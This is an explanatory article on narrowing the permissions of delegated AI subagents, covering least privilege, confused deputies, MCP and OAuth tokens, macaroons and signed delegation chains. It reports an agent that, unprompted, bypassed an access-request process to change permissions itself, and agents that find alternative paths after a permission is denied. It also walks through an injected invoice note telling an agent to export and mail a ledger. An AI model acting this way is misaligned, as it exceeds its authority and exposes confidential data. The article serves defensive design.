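# Task narrowing in delegated AI agents: whether a subtask's permissions should shrink to its stated purpose, and who should enforce the limit

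## What is handed over when an AI agent delegates a subtask?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and connects to tools, so that the model's output can act on other systems, for example by querying a database, changing a file or sending a message. Each action starts as a tool call, a structured request from the model. The program, called the agent framework (or "harness" by some developers), carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next call or its answer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of these tools act on other systems.

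Larger jobs are often split among several agents. An orchestrator receives the user's request and delegates parts of it to subagents, which are agents that another agent starts or calls. A subagent needs access to data and tools, and the easiest way to provide it is to give the subagent all the orchestrator's permissions. Task narrowing is the stricter practice of limiting a delegated subtask's permissions to what its stated purpose needs. In conventional software, an engineer can work out those needs beforehand because the code fixes which component calls which. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, argue that this is harder with agents because they have no such fixed plan: the user gives a goal, the agent chooses operations as it goes, and two routes to the same goal may use different data.

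### A manager, an assistant and a subagent

A finance manager asks an AI assistant to find out why the March invoices do not match the company's ledger and to send a summary to a colleague, Priya. The assistant has five permissions, which let it read invoices (invoices.read), read and change ledger entries (ledger.read and ledger.write), export the ledger as a file (ledger.export), and send mail in the manager's name (mail.send).

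The assistant, acting as orchestrator, starts a subagent and gives it the subtask "list the March invoices that have no ledger entry". The subagent only has to read the invoices and the ledger to make that list.

The subagent can receive the wording of the subtask, some context, and permissions. The wording here is one narrow sentence. The context is everything else in the subagent's input, such as the manager's earlier messages, documents or the results of previous tool calls. A framework could pass on all of it or none. More context helps with questions that the wording leaves open, such as whether an invoice dated 31 March is "missing" if its entry is dated 2 April, but it also exposes more confidential text to an agent that may not need it.

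A subagent's permissions determine which of its calls other systems will carry out, however the subtask is worded. The instruction "List the March invoices" goes to a model and never reaches the ledger. If the subagent can use all five permissions, it can overwrite ledger entries even though its subtask mentions only a list. This can happen without anyone intending harm. A subagent that finds a dozen invoices without entries might try to finish the job helpfully by making a call to add the missing entries, and the ledger would accept it.

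Leaving the write tool off the subagent's tool list does not settle the matter either. Zhou and Zhang distinguish tool availability, which determines what an agent can call, from authorization, which determines what it may do.

### Permission, scope and token

A permission is a rule that lets a named party do a given operation on a given resource. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, gives reading and writing as an example of two different permissions. Its glossary also distinguishes two acts that people often confuse. To authenticate is to verify the identity of whoever makes a request, and to authorize is to grant access to something. Even if the ledger service verifies beyond doubt that a request comes from the manager's assistant, that alone is no reason to allow it.

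A program usually proves its permissions by presenting a token, a digital credential that a service accepts. The permissions a token carries are its scope. OAuth is the common standard for issuing tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines a way for an application to get limited access to a web service on behalf of the person who controls the data. The alternative was to give the application that person's password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft revision from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, lists the problems with sharing passwords. One is that the owner could shut out a single application only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. An OAuth token instead has a stated scope and a lifetime.

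OAuth already limits what an application may do, but it sets those limits for the whole application when the user approves access. The manager's assistant is one application, so it has the same permissions whether it is reconciling invoices or writing to Priya.

### One tool call, from the manager to the ledger

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for the messages that pass between agents and tools. Its main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the announcement of its July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Authorization under MCP is optional, and when developers use it over the web, it follows OAuth.

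Suppose the invoice example runs on MCP. The manager's sentence reaches the orchestrator, whose model produces a call to start a subagent, with the subtask as text. The framework starts the subagent. After reading the invoices, the subagent produces its own tool call, which contains the name of a ledger search tool and "March" as an argument. The call is only text in an agreed format, so nothing has happened outside the framework yet.

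The framework turns that text into a web request and attaches a token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the token on every request. It is sent as a bearer token, which works for any program that presents it. In the example, the framework uses the same ledger token for both agents, with ledger.read, ledger.write and ledger.export in its scope, so the ledger cannot use the token to distinguish the subagent from the orchestrator.

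The request may pass through a gateway, a separate server that relays tool calls and can refuse them. Since July 2026, MCP requests have carried the tool's name in a header, the part of a web request that a server can read without opening the message itself, so a gateway can sort or block calls by tool name alone.

The ledger service then validates the token, checks that it was issued for this service, and looks for ledger.read in its scope. It finds the permission and returns the March entries. If the permission were missing, the service should refuse with the error "insufficient_scope" and name the scope that the operation needs. Under MCP, an application acting for a user should then request a new token with the missing scope added to all those it requested before. An assistant that follows this rule accumulates permissions over a long working day.

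| Party | What it has to go on | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | The purpose of the task, including what went unsaid | Accounts in the company's systems |
| Orchestrator | The request, the conversation, the list of tools | The use of five permissions, through the framework |
| Subagent | The subtask and any context passed along | The use of the same five permissions |
| Agent framework | The text that both agents receive and produce | The tokens |
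| Gateway | The tool name, the arguments, the token | The power to refuse a call |
| Ledger service | The tool name, the arguments, the token | The ledger |

The framework does not pass the manager's purpose on to the tool servers. This is deliberate in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose architecture page specifies that the full conversation stays with the host (MCP's term for the application that runs the model) and that tool servers receive only the context they need. This protects the manager's privacy, but it also means that the ledger service, which has the last chance to stop a wrong write, must decide without access to the manager's request.

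### Three principles from older computer security

Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial, which Levchenko (2017) excerpts in *Principles* for a university course, lists eight design principles for protecting information. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. The main reason is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also means that fewer programs hold any given privilege, so investigators have fewer to examine when someone misuses it.

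Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". It requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and caution about reusing the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. Delegation makes such changes likely. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can carry on after its parent has changed the plan, so a subagent might still be querying the ledger after the manager has dropped the question.

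A system can apply complete mediation and still violate least privilege. In the example, the ledger service does its part for complete mediation by checking every request. But it checks each one against a token that allows more than the subtask needs, so a write would pass the check just as a read would.

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its permissions for someone who lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells the story behind the term. Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, let customers run a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Customers could also choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The customer had no permission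 to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the customer, with no way to indicate which one it was using for which file. His colleagues first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and authorize its use. The customer would then have had to supply a capability for the output file, and could not have supplied one for the billing records.

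The subagent is in a similar position to the compiler. Its ledger token carries the manager's authority for everything the assistant might do with the ledger, and a call made with that token does not show which task it serves. The MCP specification uses Hardy's term for a related weakness, in which attackers can exploit servers that stand between an application and another company's service (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

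### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one body of text. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in a document, web page or tool result that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction.

Suppose the notes field of one supplier's March invoice contains an instruction for any system that reads it to export the ledger and mail the file to an outside address. The subagent's job requires it to read the invoice. If it follows the instruction, it calls the export tool and then the mail tool. The tokens are genuine and scoped for both calls, so an ordinary permission check allows them.

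Surapani and colleagues class this as a variant of the confused deputy, in which an agent uses the user's authority to act on untrusted content. The comparison fits the permissions well but the program less well. An engineer could in principle have found every place where Hardy's compiler wrote a file, though Hardy thought that would be laborious, but nobody can list every sentence that will mislead a language model.

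The agent needs outside text to do its work, so withholding all of it is not a remedy. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may shape a decision from a source that has the right to approve one. An invoice may supply an amount, and the staff directory may supply Priya's address, but neither can authorize sending the ledger to anyone. A human clerk makes this distinction easily, but a model receives both kinds of text through the same channel, so a limit that has to hold even when the model gets it wrong must be enforced outside the model.

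### The chain of parties

Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties to a tool call in five layers, according to where authority comes from. The user, here the finance manager, is at the top, and every later action should trace back to something the user delegated. Next is the operator, the organization that sets up the agent, chooses its tools and provides its credentials. In the example this is the manager's company, which may forbid things the manager asks for. The orchestrator, the subagent and the service that carries out the call follow in that order. The framework and the gateway have no layer of their own because they are places where a check can happen rather than sources of authority.

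Authority should shrink or stay the same at each step down the delegation chain, a rule that security engineers call attenuation. Text also travels back up the chain. The invoice store, at the bottom, has no authority over the task, but its contents go straight into the subagent's input. Surapani and colleagues therefore ask what authority each call has received through the chain and whether the content that prompted the call was allowed to use that authority.

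Someone therefore has to decide whether the subagent handling the manager's subtask should have narrower permissions than the assistant. If so, they need a standard for how far to narrow them, and the subtask's wording, the manager's original request and the company's rules may each give a different one. Dropping ledger.write, for instance, requires judging that "list" does not include "correct". A program, whether the framework, the gateway or the ledger service, then has to refuse any attempted write.

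## Should a subtask have fewer permissions than the agent that assigns it?

If the invoice subtask were narrowed, the subagent would keep invoices.read and ledger.read but lose ledger.write, ledger.export and mail.send. The manager would still get the list. Whether narrowing is worthwhile depends on what the subagent could do with the three permissions it would lose, and on what the company gives up by withholding them.

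### Errors, injected instructions and unrequested help

Suppose the subagent confuses two invoice numbers and tries to overwrite the wrong ledger entry. If it has ledger.write, the call succeeds, and someone has to notice and repair the damage. Without that permission, the ledger rejects the call, and the only result is a failed request. Narrowing permissions does not make the model more accurate, so the same confusion could still put a wrong invoice on the list, which no permission check would catch.

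The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six national cyber agencies for organisations that build or use agents, discusses this risk. In one of its invented scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can then use all the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made the calls. Narrower permissions would have limited what the attacker could do.

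Another of the agencies' scenarios is harder to fix. A company lets an update agent write anywhere in the file system so that it can install patches. An insider asks it to install a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them. To prevent this, the company would have to restrict writing to the folders that patches change, since the agent still needs write access to install them. That requires much finer permissions than "read" and "write".

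Narrowing also helps against injected instructions. The narrowed subagent could not carry out the instructions in the supplier's note, because it can neither export the ledger nor send mail. But the subagent returns text to the orchestrator, which still has all five permissions. If that text includes the note, the orchestrator may follow it, and narrowing the subagent does not prevent this. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes how one agent can accept another's faulty output as valid input.

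Sometimes an agent exceeds its task with no attacker involved. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* (November 2026), Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes an incident from his own team's testing of an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request it was supposed to file and called the service that changes permissions. Nobody had told it to. This is one incident, reported without a transcript or a count of other runs, so it shows that this can happen but gives little indication of how often.

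Vuppala's remedy is to give the agent a connection that can only check who has access. A separate service holds the permission to change access, and the agent never sees that service's credential. If the agent tries to change access, the application refuses the call, whether a deadline, a misleading document or the model's own reasoning led to it. This is an advantage of permission limits over attempts to correct the model's behaviour, because nobody has to work out the cause of a bad call before stopping it.

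Limiting a subagent's permissions does not stop it from using the remaining ones for more than its task requires. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents can stay within their permissions and still exceed the scope of the task. For example, a subagent with the invoices.read permission could read ten years of invoices to answer a question about March.

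### Tracing responsibility

An old argument for least privilege is that it makes actions easier to trace. If a ledger entry changes overnight and only one agent could have written to it, investigators know where to start. This assumes that the log can distinguish the agents. Vuppala points out that when an agent uses a shared administrator account, the log shows the account but not the employee who made the request. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly similarly notes that when several agents share one account, their actions look alike in the log.

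Separate credentials would help trace an action to the agent that took it, even if each credential carried broad permissions, but narrowing the shared account would not. Companies usually adopt separate credentials and narrower permissions together, because giving a subagent fewer permissions than the orchestrator requires either its own credential or a check in front of the shared one. Tracing still depends mostly on the separate identity and the log.

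Narrow permissions can make errors harder to investigate. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, planning, retrieval and execution agents each work within a limited scope but together produce a wrong payment. Nobody can easily determine which agent caused it. Reid and colleagues describe cases where no single step was decisive because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. They recommend logging the whole chain of calls and handoffs, and assigning accountability to named people beforehand instead of relying on finding a culprit afterwards.

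### Who recommends narrowing

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero argue that permissions should narrow at every handover. They write that an agent delegating part of its task must not pass on all its authority, but must issue a permission limited to "the strict subset of resources required for that specific sub-task". This is meant to prevent a compromised agent at the end of a chain from endangering the whole system. They also want limits on operations within a resource, such as read-only access to particular rows of a table.

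Reid and colleagues recommend "delegation scope attenuation" as a defense against confused deputy failures: "Downstream agents should receive attenuated, task-specific permissions rather than inheriting broad upstream authority." They add that each agent should recheck its authority at the time of every privileged action, because permissions may change during a long task.

The six agencies' guide came out on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). CISA, the US cyber security agency, wrote it with the American NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its main text recommends limiting an agent's privileges to the minimum its task requires. The advice about delegation is in an appendix of prerequisites, which tells organisations to "dynamically scope privilege for sub-tasks and revoke elevated rights immediately when finished". The guide is not binding. It also tells organisations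 to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, so the agencies do not regard narrowing as enough to make an agent safe with sensitive ones.

None of these three documents reports an experiment on narrowing, so although they are good evidence of what security specialists recommend, they don't show how much harm narrowing prevents.

The O'Reilly article goes further than the rest. Its author, who has a stake in the question because he or she is developing a token protocol for delegation, wants every subagent to have "strictly fewer permissions than the parent". Taken literally, this cannot work as a general rule. If an orchestrator had five permissions, its subagent could have at most four, the next subagent at most three, and the fifth subagent in the chain would have none, even if its task required some. The rule could still work if a shorter lifetime or a smaller set of records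 counted as "fewer" permissions, but removing anything serves no purpose when the parent already has only what the subtask needs.

### Needs that appear only during the work

Suppose the subagent starts with its two read permissions and finds that one supplier's invoices went into the ledger in batches. The ledger's search tool shows only the total for each batch, while the exported file lists each invoice. The subagent needs ledger.export to tell which invoices are missing, and nobody could have known that from the instruction "list the March invoices that have no ledger entry".

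For such cases Zhou and Zhang propose staged authorization. The user or the company first authorizes a limited exploration. The agent then looks for a plan that fits the permissions it already has. If it finds none, it asks for a specific additional permission, which needs separate approval. Here the subagent would ask for an export of the March batches once it had found them.

The proposal assumes that looking is less dangerous than acting. This is plausible for the ledger, where a wrong entry would do more harm than an unnecessary search. It is much less plausible for medical or payroll records, where reading itself may be the harm the limits are meant to prevent. Exploration also exposes the agent to untrusted text before it makes its request. The supplier's note could contain a claim that the comparison requires an export, and the subagent might pass this on as its own finding. Whoever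 approves the added permission needs reasons beyond the subagent's explanation. Zhou and Zhang suggest staged authorization as a direction for research and have not tested it.

In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose using a budget to limit an agent's permissions. The agent starts with a small baseline and can request more within an envelope that its owner has set in advance. Each addition uses part of the budget, and the amount rises with the power of the permissions the agent holds. The amount is infinite for combinations the agent must never hold, which might include ledger.export together with mail.send. Repeated requests use more of the budget, which refills over time, and persistent demand prompts the owner to reconsider the baseline.

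The planner, the part of the agent that chooses the steps, has access to these costs and can give back permissions it no longer uses. A separate issuer enforces the ceilings, so the hard limits hold whatever the planner chooses. But saving budget depends on the planner's choices, and Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that planners do not inherently conserve their budgets. Developers would have to make conservation a criterion for selecting plans.

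### Refused calls

Narrow permissions will sometimes block a call that the manager would have allowed. According to Reid and colleagues, companies often get an agent through their risk assessment by restricting its actions so tightly that assessors can list them all, which leaves mainly narrow, procedural uses. Tight restrictions can limit a subtask in the same way. For example, if the subagent is not allowed to export the ledger, it may return a list that is wrong for every supplier with batch entries.

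Such a refusal is less of a setback for a subagent than for a single agent, because the orchestrator still has the missing permission. The subagent can report that it needs the export, and the orchestrator can run it and pass back only the lines for March. This takes extra model calls and time, but the subagent never gets access to the rest of the file.

This works only if the subagent reports the refusal, but agents often try another approach instead. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a user denies a permission. One interviewee refused several requests, saw the agent carry on with another approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. The alternative is often welcome, for instance when the agent finds a way to do the task without sensitive data, but not when it leads to the result the user was trying to prevent.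 If a manager refuses mail.send to keep a ledger inside the company, the agent could still expose the ledger by putting it in a shared folder.

A useful refusal therefore has to include a next step for the agent. In Vuppala's design, the assistant tells the employee that it cannot grant access itself and that her request is awaiting approval. It also offers a backup approver if company policy names one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and that systems keep partly working when some functions fail.

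### Approval fatigue

Narrow permissions produce requests for more access, and someone has to answer them. If the manager always does, there may soon be more requests than anyone can read carefully. This can lead to approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing many similar ones.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents that work on users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, approval was automatic, in some cases because users had switched on a mode that allows every action rather than answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt did not tell the user enough. A prompt to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script. Because people file reports when something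 has gone wrong, these figures do not show how often approval fails in ordinary use.

Users who frequently approve an agent's actions may still be paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, enabled automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may be watching the work as it happens instead of checking each action beforehand. That is reasonable for file edits, which a user can undo, but it doesn't help with an email that has already been sent.

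*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that Michael and Roesner examined 21 proposals and 5 commercial agents and found that current systems often make users choose between repeated approval and an automated review they cannot inspect. The paper also cites a test in which automated reviewers missed some calls that went beyond deliberately ambiguous instructions.

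There are several ways to ask people less often:

- The user can approve a plan instead of every step, an option that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds in some existing systems. The manager would approve "compare the March invoices with the ledger, exporting batch entries if necessary" once.
- An approval can cover later calls as long as its conditions still hold. Zhou and Zhang suggest this because several tool calls often carry out one decision.
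- The system can sort requests by risk. Tomašev and colleagues would let low-stakes steps run without interruption and demand a justification or manual intervention where uncertainty is high.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security* identifies sorting by risk as the only approach said to offer both high security and little fatigue, but also as the only one that no production system has adopted. A company that tries it can still measure the result by planting known bad requests among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch, as Reid and colleagues suggest.

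Fatigue is a good argument against asking a person every time a subagent lacks a permission, but a weaker argument for granting broad permissions. If a manager clicks "always allow" after the thirtieth prompt, the subagent ends up with roughly the permissions a broad grant would have given it at the start. By then the manager has also lost time, and the log contains thirty approvals that look like considered decisions.

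### Harm divided among subtasks

An attacker can also divide a harmful job into innocent-looking parts. Tomašev and colleagues warn that harmful intent often becomes visible only when someone puts the results together. Suppose a request leads the orchestrator to start three subagents. One lists suppliers with their bank details, another turns the list into plain text, and the third emails a text to an address that supposedly belongs to Priya. Each has only the permissions its subtask needs, but together they send the suppliers' bank details to a stranger.

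Data can leak without an attacker. The O'Reilly article describes an agent that is allowed to read quarterly revenue figures and asks a charting agent to graph them. The charting agent sends the figures to an outside service to draw the graph, so they leave the company even though each agent stayed within its scope as it interpreted it.

Broad permissions would not have prevented either case. With all five permissions, a single subagent could have read the data and mailed it without any handover. Narrowing at least forces the bank details to pass through the orchestrator, because no subagent can both read and send them. A check there could compare the text with the recipient. But it has to examine the combination, because separate checks on each subagent's permissions would find nothing wrong. The ceilings of Parkinson and colleagues do this for permissions held together, and limits that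 several subagents share also examine the combination.

### The needs of a task depend on the plan

Zhou and Zhang point out that two ways of reaching the same goal can use different permissions. If so, there is no single set of permissions that a subtask needs, although the discussion so far has assumed there is.

In their example, an assistant prepares a report from approved records and delivers it to a named recipient. The user has granted access to those records and permission to deliver the result. In the local plan, the assistant uses only the approved records and processes them itself. In the hosted plan, it collects a broader dataset and uploads it to an analysis service that another company might run. Both plans produce an accurate and complete report.

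| Permission | Local plan | Hosted plan | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the approved records | Needed | Needed | Yes |
| Read the broader dataset | Not needed | Needed | No |
| Send data to the hosted service | Not needed | Needed | No |
| Deliver the report to the recipient | Needed | Needed | Yes |

A flawless program that received only the hosted plan and cut its permissions to the minimum would still grant all four, because the plan would fail if any one were missing. Yet two of the four are unnecessary for the report. That excess was introduced earlier, when the agent chose the plan.

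Zhou and Zhang therefore put the choice of plan first. Let Π be the set of candidate plans that reach the goal with at least the required quality. For each plan π in Π, let A(π) be the permissions that π requires, and let G be the permissions currently granted. The agent should look for

π ∈ Π such that A(π) ⊆ G,

that is, a plan good enough for the purpose whose required permissions all lie within the grant. The local plan meets this condition and the hosted plan does not. If several plans meet it, the agent should compare how much access and disclosure each involves, what it costs to run, and how much effort it demands of the user. If none does, the system can propose a specific extension of G, offer a reduced result, or ask the user to clarify the task.

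The condition A(π) ⊆ G excludes few plans unless somebody has already limited G. If the grant included the broader dataset and the hosted service, both plans would satisfy it, and only the later comparison could favour the local one. Choosing a plan that needs few permissions is therefore no substitute for narrowing the grant. It also requires a planner that can tell which permissions each plan would need. Parkinson and colleagues argue that a planner cannot reliably limit its use of authority it has no way to observe.

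Whoever sets the required quality also influences the permissions, probably without noticing. Suppose that for the invoices a local comparison finds 95 of every 100 missing entries and a hosted matching service finds 99. If the manager accepts 90, both plans are in Π and the local one is chosen because it needs fewer permissions. If the manager insists on 98, only the hosted plan remains, and it needs permission to send the company's invoices to an outsider.

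This method cannot rank some plans. One plan might read the payroll ledger but keep the data inside the company, while another doesn't read payroll but discloses invoices to an outside service. Neither set of permissions contains the other, so neither is "the least". Zhou and Zhang suggest presenting such plans side by side with their trade-offs. Someone must then decide which exposure is worse, and the subtask's stated purpose will seldom determine that.

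### Never more than the parent, or exactly enough

Attenuation requires the subagent's permissions, S, to be a subset of the parent's permissions, P. None of the objections above counts against this rule. A program can check it by comparing two lists, without understanding the task. Tomašev, Reid and their colleagues, the O'Reilly article, and Zhou and Zhang all accept some form of the rule.

Attenuation narrows the permissions that one agent passes to another, but a called agent may also have permissions of its own. In the O'Reilly article's example, a payer asks a bookkeeping agent for a payment, which a banking agent then makes. Only the banking agent needs access to the bank account, so it rightly has a permission that the bookkeeping agent lacks. This is hard to reconcile with the article's own requirement that subagents have strictly fewer permissions than their parents. It also creates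 a confused deputy problem, because the bookkeeping agent could lead the banking agent to make a payment that nobody authorized. Attenuation does not prevent this, so the banking agent's service has to verify that the request came from someone entitled to make it.

The stricter rule, S = A(π), gives a subtask exactly the permissions it needs, but there is less agreement on it. It requires a plan before the work begins and a standard of quality that the manager may not have stated. Even advocates of narrowing make exceptions. Tomašev and colleagues would let agents keep standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks with reversible effects. They would make permissions expire with the task only in high-stakes domains such as healthcare.

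Any permission set S between the two rules, A(π) ⊆ S ⊆ P, lets the subagent carry out its plan and gives it nothing that the orchestrator lacks. For the invoice subtask, A(π) contains two permissions and P contains five, so S has eight possible values. Withholding ledger.write and mail.send takes little judgment, because making a list involves neither changing the ledger nor sending mail. Two careful people could disagree about whether to include ledger.export, at least until someone has looked at how the supplier's batches appear in the ledger.

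## How are permissions narrowed at each delegation?

Suppose the company decides that the invoice subtask needs only invoices.read and ledger.read. At 10:00 the orchestrator starts the subagent with these two permissions, limits both to records from March, and sets them to expire after ten minutes. Some invoices are scans, so the subagent starts another subagent, the reader, to copy out their numbers and amounts. The reader doesn't need the ledger, so it gets only invoices.read.

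| Agent | Permissions | Records | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | invoices.read, ledger.read, ledger.write, ledger.export, mail.send | All | 11:00 |
| Subagent | invoices.read, ledger.read | March | 10:10 |
| Reader | invoices.read | March | 10:10 |

No row allows anything that the row above it does not, so both delegations follow the attenuation rule. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, applies the rule to whole calls, including their arguments. If C(T) is the set of calls that a token T allows, then

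C(child) ⊆ C(parent).

Reading the March ledger and reading the April ledger are different calls, so adding "March only" to a permission shrinks the set of allowed calls even though the permission's name stays the same. A separate rule prevents a child token from expiring later than its parent.

Suppose the subagent finds a missing entry and tries to add it. The ledger rejects the write because the subagent lacks ledger.write. The subagent cannot get around this by starting the reader with ledger.write, because the reader's permissions, {invoices.read, ledger.write}, would not be a subset of the subagent's, {invoices.read, ledger.read}.

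### Subset and intersection

In practice there are several lists of permissions to reconcile. The manager has her own, the company limits what the assistant may do for anyone, and each type of subagent may have standing limits as well. If U, O and R are the permissions of the user, the orchestrator and the subagent's role, the subagent may do only what all three allow:

S = U ∩ O ∩ R.

Red Hat, a software company, built a demonstration on this principle. In it, a fictional user, Bob, belongs to the finance and admin departments and can open three of five documents. He delegates to a summarizing agent that is limited to finance and engineering. Bob and the agent have only finance in common, so the agent can open two documents for him, a financial report and a public document. Another agent has access to every department, but it can't open personnel documents for Bob because he can't open them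 himself. The system refuses any agent request that is not made on behalf of a user.

An intersection is never larger than any of the sets in it, so this method always satisfies the subset rule. It differs from a subset check when an agent asks for too much. A subset check rejects a request to give the reader ledger.write, so the subagent gets an error immediately. An intersection drops ledger.write without rejecting the request, so the reader starts work without that permission, and the problem may not appear until a call fails.

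U, O and R are also the same for every task. Bob's summarizing agent has the same limits whether he asks about one report or all of them. Task narrowing therefore requires a fourth set, T, containing what this particular subtask needs:

S = U ∩ O ∩ R ∩ T.

Administrators can write the other three sets in advance, but someone or something has to work out T for each subtask.

An intersection would be too strict in the earlier payment example. The bookkeeping agent has no access to the bank account, so the banking agent would lose its own access and could not pay anyone.

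### Macaroons

The orchestrator could ask a central server for a narrower token every time it starts a subagent. In 2014, Birgisson and colleagues introduced an alternative called the macaroon. Any holder can add conditions to this token, but nobody can remove them.

Macaroons use an HMAC, a function that computes a short signature from a text and a secret key. Anyone who has the key and the text can compute the signature, but nobody can work backwards from the signature to the key. In the example, the company's token server shares a secret key K with the invoice store and the ledger. It writes an identifier that stands for the assistant's five permissions, computes

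s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier),

and gives both to the orchestrator. To restrict the token, the orchestrator adds conditions one at a time and uses each signature as the key for the next:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only invoices.read or ledger.read")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "only March")

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "before 10:10")

The subagent receives the identifier, the three conditions and s₃, but none of the earlier signatures. It adds a condition for the reader in the same way:

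s₄ = HMAC(s₃, "only invoices.read").

When the reader calls the invoice store, the store repeats the calculation from K. If the result equals s₄, nobody has altered the conditions, and the store then checks that the call meets all of them.

Suppose the subagent uses its macaroon to request ledger.write. The signature is correct, but the call fails the condition that allows only the two read permissions. If the subagent deletes that condition, the ledger computes a different signature and rejects the token. To make a matching signature, the subagent would need s₀, which it never received and cannot derive from s₃. Adding a condition such as "ledger.write is allowed" does not help either, because each condition is another test the call must pass. None of these steps requires contacting the token server, but the ledger must be able to evaluate the condition "only March".

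The method has two weaknesses. Macaroons do not include proof of possession, as Niyikiza points out, so anyone who copies one can use it. A related IETF draft, *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), also notes that every service able to verify macaroons holds the key used to create them. An attacker who broke into the invoice store could therefore issue tokens for the ledger.

### A chain of signed tokens

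Niyikiza's draft replaces the shared secret with key pairs. A holder signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key but cannot use that key to create one. The first version appeared in March 2026 and a revision in June. The draft is an individual proposal with no formal standing at the IETF, and the revision expires on 17 December 2026 unless someone renews it.

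Each token lists the tools its holder may call and the limits on their arguments. It also contains an expiry time, the holder's public key, the token's position in the chain and the chain's maximum length. Every token except the first contains a hash of its parent, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the parent.

To delegate, the orchestrator's side writes a new token with the two read tools, limits the month to March, sets the expiry to 10:10 and enters the subagent's public key. It then signs the token with the orchestrator's private key. The subagent does the same for the reader. When the reader makes a call, it presents all three tokens and signs the call itself. The service, or a gateway in front of it, then verifies the chain:

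1. It verifies the orchestrator's token with the issuer's public key, which an administrator installed beforehand.
2. For each later token, it verifies that the holder of the parent signed it and that the hash matches the parent.
3. It compares each token with its parent and rejects any added tool, looser limit, later expiry or excessive length.
4. It checks the requested tool and arguments against the last token.
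5. It verifies the signature on the call with the public key in the last token.

The check is offline, meaning the service does not need to contact the issuer. If the reader asks for ledger.write with its own token, the call fails at step 4. If the subagent had written ledger.write into the reader's token, the subagent's signature would be genuine, but the chain would fail at step 3.

In step 3, comparing two lists of tools is easy, but comparing limits on arguments is harder because those limits can be formulas. The March version shows how a simple comparison of formulas can fail. If a parent allows amounts below 10,000, a child could repeat that limit word for word and then append "or below 1,000,000", which would raise the limit a hundredfold. The draft therefore accepts an added clause only in a form that cannot loosen the original.

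This caution also blocks some legitimate narrowing. If a parent token excludes accounts A and B, a child that also excludes C is narrower. But the March version requires services to reject that child if the exclusion is written as a negated list, because the child's list must be identical to the parent's. The orchestrator's side would then have to get a new token from the issuer. Wrongly refusing a call is safer than wrongly allowing one, but a company with complicated limits would lose some of the benefit of working offline.

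After Niyikiza announced the June version on the OAuth mailing list, a participant who signed as Neil asked why it did not simply use macaroons. He noted that adding a condition to a macaroon removes the previous signature, while in the draft the parent tokens stay valid and travel with the child. He asked what would stop an agent at the end of the chain from sending the first token back to the orchestrator. Under the draft, that agent cannot use the token to call a tool as the orchestrator, because it would need the orchestrator's private key to sign the call. But in Neil's case the token goes to another agent, which might take it as evidence of authority. The draft does not define how agents exchange tokens, so developers would have to prevent this themselves.

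The draft also does not limit which permitted calls an agent makes, in what order or how often, so the reader could fetch the same March invoice a thousand times with a valid token. Niyikiza recommends rate limits, logging and monitoring. An automated search found no counterexample to the comparison rules with up to eight limits and eight values, but verification of the remaining types was still in progress in March.

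### OAuth Token Exchange

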